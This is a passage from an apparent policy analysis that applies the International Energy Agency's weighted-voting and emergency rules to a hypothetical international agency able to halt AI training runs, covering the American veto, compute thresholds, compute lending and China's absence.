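The table applies the IEA's method to several measures. It assumes that the members other than China hold all the compute outside China. In practice some countries would stay out, which would raise the American share further.

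| Basis for the votes | US compute votes | US combined votes | Everyone else | Can the US block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil consumption votes, for comparison | 42 | 45 | 145 | No |
| Number of data centres or their electricity use, with China | 45 | 48 | 142 | No |
| AI compute supplied since 2022, with China | 72 | 75 | 115 | No, it needs one other state |
| The same, without China | 80 | 83 | 107 | Yes |
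| AI supercomputers in March 2025, with China | 75 | 78 | 112 | Yes |
| The same, without China | 88 | 91 | 99 | Yes |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China had 15 per cent.

With 72 compute votes, the United States would be just short of a veto. The other 29 members would have 115 votes, one more than they needed to pass a proposal, so a single abstention among them would defeat one that the United States opposed. If countries outside the agency held slightly more than 2 per cent of the world's compute, the American share would round up to 74, which would be enough for a veto.

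The US share of new AI compute has also risen. It was 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's data, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

The United States could veto proposals but could not pass them alone. If every member voted, it would need 14 other states to reach half of the general votes. Any 14 would be enough, even 14 with no compute votes, because their 42 general votes and the American 83 make 125. In the IEA, the United States and the 14 smallest oil consumers have only 92 votes, so their proposal would fail.

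The compute votes of the other members would therefore have no effect. In the version without China, a majority needs the United States and at least 14 other states, and every such group has enough combined votes. A country with 3 per cent of the members' compute would have the same influence as a country with none. The Banzhaf index of voting power is about 24 per cent for the United States and 2.6 per cent for each of the other 29. The American figure is well below the country's 44 per cent share of the combined votes, even though the United States would be essential to every winning coalition and each of the others to only about one in nine.

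The IEA's founders faced a smaller version of this problem in 1974 and solved it with general votes. The same remedy is available for compute. If *n* states have *g* general votes each, and a majority takes 60 per cent of the combined votes, one state can block a majority when its compute votes exceed

40 + *g* × (0.4*n* − 1).

For 30 states with three general votes each, this gives 73. With four general votes each, the veto would start at 85 compute votes, and with five it would start at 96. In the version without China, four general votes each would be enough to remove the American veto. The other members would then have 136 votes and need 132, so they could pass a decision with only one small state missing. The founders could also cap any member's compute votes at 73 or lower. Either change would require the country with most of the chips to accept less voting power than the formula gives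 it.

A smaller alliance would be even more dependent on Washington. If it had ten members with three general votes each, 50 compute votes would be enough for a veto.

The weights would also go out of date quickly. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China's share of compute was about 20 per cent in 2019, 40 per cent at the start of 2022 and 15 per cent in March 2025, although the 2022 peak may reflect poor coverage. If an agency founded in 2022 had used those figures and followed the IEA in requiring unanimity to change the votes, China could still hold 40 compute votes. An AI agency would need to update the weights automatically, so its members would have to trust the data every year.

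### Starting and ending an emergency

Under the IEA's reversed vote, emergency measures start after a staff finding unless a special majority of 23 states with 114 combined votes stops them. If the United States had 83 votes, no such majority could form without it, so it could keep an emergency in force against the wishes of all the other members, at least until the staff found that the danger had passed. To stop an emergency, it would need the support of 22 other states.

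This arrangement would suit the United States badly, since it hosts most of the world's AI data centres. It would rarely need the power to prolong a halt on its own companies, because it could order one under its own laws. It would want the power to end a halt, but any eight members could keep one going, even if none of them had an AI data centre.

The United States accepted the reversed vote for oil, even though it could not have stopped the measures alone. But the oil treaty limited what it was agreeing to. A finding of a shortage led to a 7 or 10 per cent cut in oil consumption and to sharing under a published formula, and anything deeper needed another vote. A promise to halt training runs whenever officials found a danger would have no such limit unless the founders wrote one in, such as a maximum length for a halt or a list of the projects an order could cover. Without one, the United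 States would be unlikely to join.

Limits of this kind would need a unanimous vote, which the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* requires for measures outside the treaty. Oil shortages are similar enough that the IEA's founders could set out the response in 1974. AI emergencies may vary too much for that, and the less a compute agency's founders foresee, the more often it would need a unanimous vote, in which weighting votes by compute makes no difference.

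The American veto would have more effect before an emergency than during one. If the staff declined to make a finding, other members would need an ordinary majority to act, and the United States could prevent it. Under Article 59 the Governing Board also decides by majority on the budget and on matters concerning the Secretariat, which probably include the appointment of the Executive Director. A country with 77 votes could block any candidate it expected to make findings it disliked. The agency could therefore be formally free to act against its largest member but have a director whom that member had approved.

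### A number in place of 7 per cent

The IEA's staff compare a loss of oil with a percentage of past consumption. The nearest equivalent for a dangerous AI project is the size of a training run in FLOP, which governments already use. But Ansari notes that the compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, while the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has no formula for adjusting it. One group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶, which would keep pace with that growth in training compute for about twenty months.

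A developer could also stay below the line by training a model on the output of a larger one, or by splitting the work among several companies. Crossing the line would not be an emergency, since developers would do it routinely. The staff could use the figure to choose which projects to examine, but to find that one was dangerous they would need other evidence, such as its result on a test of dangerous abilities that members had agreed on beforehand. A test score can be as definite as 7 per cent, but governments would argue much more about what it meant.

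Reallocation is a better fit, because the emergency would be a loss of capacity. But the IEA's formula would miss even large losses, because compute is growing so fast. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The IEA would compare compute in October 2026 with the average for the year that ended in June. At that growth rate, compute at the start of October would be about 2.3 times the average, so members could lose more than half of their compute and still be above it. They would have to lose about 60 per cent to reach the IEA's threshold of 7 per cent below the average.

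Comparing compute with a forecast would produce the opposite error, because an agency could declare an emergency when nobody had lost any compute they were using. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If a blockade stopped its deliveries, the chips already installed would keep running, but after about three weeks the world would have 7 per cent less compute than forecast.

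The most workable threshold would compare a country's compute after a sudden event, such as an earthquake, a cyberattack or a foreign supplier cutting off its cloud services, with its capacity in the month before. Billing records and electricity meters already provide most of the data. The threshold would resemble the IEA's rule for a single member that loses more than 7 per cent of its oil, and the staff could apply it without judging how dangerous an AI system was.

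### Who would carry the cost

IEA members feared the same shortage, so each agreed to give up some oil in one crisis in return for a claim on the others' oil in the next. A halt on AI training would offer members no such exchange. In the version without China, if every member had to cut its compute by the same percentage, the United States would make 80 per cent of the total cut with 44 per cent of the combined votes. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent oil shortage, the United States would bear 31 per cent of the burden with 24 per cent of the votes.

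The burden of an order aimed at the most advanced developers would be even more concentrated. Epoch AI's middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. American companies own or run all five, so the members that host most of the remaining compute could vote for a halt while losing almost nothing themselves, and their populations would be as safe as anyone else's.

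Weighting votes by compute would therefore give most of the power to the government with the strongest commercial reason to refuse a halt. The IEA's oil-weighted votes did not have this problem, because the largest consumers had as much reason as the others to want the plan to work.

Defenders of the weights can answer that a halt takes effect only if the government that hosts the data centres enforces it, so the votes of twenty-nine governments without chips would change nothing on their own. They can add that a government with a real say is more likely to join, and more likely to carry out a decision it dislikes. Forethought found support in the academic literature only for the claim about joining. Weighted voting makes it easier to bring in powerful states, but compliance tends to be lower. If the lower compliance comes from outvoted small states, it would matter less here, because those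 states would have little to carry out.

This answer justifies a large say, but not a veto. In the IEA, the United States carries out the largest share of any measure while holding 45 of 190 votes. The answer also doesn't justify counting only chips in data centres, because a ban on exports to a dangerous project would depend on chip-making countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would have few compute votes.

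The objection also weakens as the danger grows. A system that could cause a catastrophe would threaten Americans too, so the United States would have its own reasons to stop it. The conflict of interest is sharpest over moderate dangers, where the host country might reasonably think the profits worth the risk and its neighbours might reasonably disagree. A halt may also do less economic damage than the number of idle chips suggests. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a halt covered only training, the company could use the freed chips to serve customers, and its main loss would be time against its competitors rather than revenue.

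Forethought describes a different design, used in many international commodity organisations, in which exporters and importers vote in separate groups and a decision needs a majority in each. Governments chose it because exporters wanted high prices and importers wanted low ones. An AI agency could likewise require one majority among the states that host large amounts of AI compute and another among the rest. The IEA never needed separate groups because it admitted only oil consumers, which all want cheap and reliable oil. Its two vote counts protect large and small members from each other.

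Lending compute to a country that had lost its own would be much closer to oil sharing. Suppose the members had 10 million H100-equivalents, 8 million of them in the United States. If a country with 300,000 lost half of them in an attack, the IEA's rule for a single member would have it absorb a loss of 21,000, or 7 per cent of its original compute, and claim the other 129,000 from the other members. Each lender would give up about 1.3 per cent of its compute, so the United States would supply about 106,000.

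The other members could easily cover small losses like this, and any member might suffer one. The scheme would protect its largest member poorly, however. If the United States lost a fifth of its compute, it would bear 560,000 itself and claim 1.04 million from the others, more than half of everything they had. If it lost a fifth of its oil supply under the same rule, the other members would give up about a tenth of their consumption. The United States would be joining mainly as a lender, and would want something else in return, such as its allies' co-operation on chip exports.

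Chips can't be stockpiled as cheaply as oil, so the lent capacity would have to come from machines already in service. Corvino assumes that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. If the same were true elsewhere, there would be plenty of compute to lend, but this is among the least certain figures in the estimate.

### If China stayed out

China's absence would barely affect a lending scheme, just as the IEA's members could share oil with one another whether or not the Soviet Union took part. A restriction on dangerous training is different, because a developer outside the agency could continue the same project that members had stopped.

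ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones continued at their present pace, a six-month halt would use up most of the lead. Governments that cared about the lead would want short halts or none. This calculation may exaggerate the danger, since Chinese developers keep up partly by training their models on the output of American ones, and would have less new output to copy during a halt.

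The agency's orders would still apply to the machines that Chinese users rely on abroad if the host countries were members. The same study estimates that Chinese users have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud services. It projects that they will have access to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million of them through foreign cloud services. If the agency's orders covered the machines abroad, Chinese companies would have a reason to move their work home, where members could no longer monitor it.

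China's absence would also change how many votes each member held. The United States would go from 72 compute votes, just short of the number needed for a veto, to 80, well above it. Members that wanted a check on American power would therefore have a reason to want China to join.

China would have less reason to join. With 10 compute votes, it would hold 13 of the 190 combined votes, fewer than Japan has in the IEA, and could not block anything alone. It could dispute its compute figure, because outsiders can only estimate it. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the Chinese data they use as a lower bound, and Zakaria concludes that nobody can know the total within a tight range. But China could prove that it deserved more votes only by showing inspectors its chips. Proposals that include China as a founder, such as the two-country council of Scher and colleagues, offer it a veto to give it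 a reason to join. Under the IEA's formula, no plausible measure of compute would give China a veto.

### Equal votes, or an official who acts first

Equal votes would remove the American veto and most disputes about measuring compute. With one vote per state, 16 of 30 members could order a halt, and data on chips would matter only for enforcing it. The United States would have to do nearly all the enforcing but would have only a thirtieth of the votes. The IEA's founders rejected equal votes when the largest consumer used about half of the group's oil. A country with four-fifths of the members' compute would have more reason to refuse them.

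Governments could also let an official act first and review the decision later. Under the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, an order lapses after 30 days unless a council votes to keep it. The table compares the possible combinations, assuming 30 members without China, 80 American compute votes, and every state voting.

| Rule | How a halt starts | How it ends | What the United States could do alone |
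|---|---|---|---|
| IEA rules with compute votes | The staff make a finding | 23 states with 114 combined votes stop it, or the staff find that the danger has passed | Prevent the others from stopping it |
| IEA rules with equal votes | The staff make a finding | 23 states stop it, or the staff find that the danger has passed | Nothing |
| A weighted vote before any action | 15 states with 114 combined votes agree | The order expires, or members vote to end it | Prevent any halt |
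| An official acts first, with equal votes on review | The official gives an order | It lapses after 30 days unless 16 states keep it | Nothing |
| An official acts first, with weighted votes on review | The official gives an order | It lapses after 30 days unless 15 states with 114 combined votes keep it | End it after 30 days |

The United States' 83 votes have opposite effects in the first and last rows. A state with a blocking minority can prevent agreement and so preserve the default outcome. If members fail to agree, the emergency continues under the IEA's rules but lapses under the draft treaty's timetable. The founders could therefore keep the same allocation of votes and give the United States either the power to prolong a halt or the power to end one.

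The last row is probably the easiest for such a country to accept, since the most it could lose against its will is 30 days of a training run that may take several months. The other members would get an immediate halt without a vote that Washington could block, and a month to examine the project and make their case. They could not extend the halt if the United States disagreed at the end of that month. The treaty would also have to bar repeat orders without new evidence, or the American right to end a halt would be worthless.
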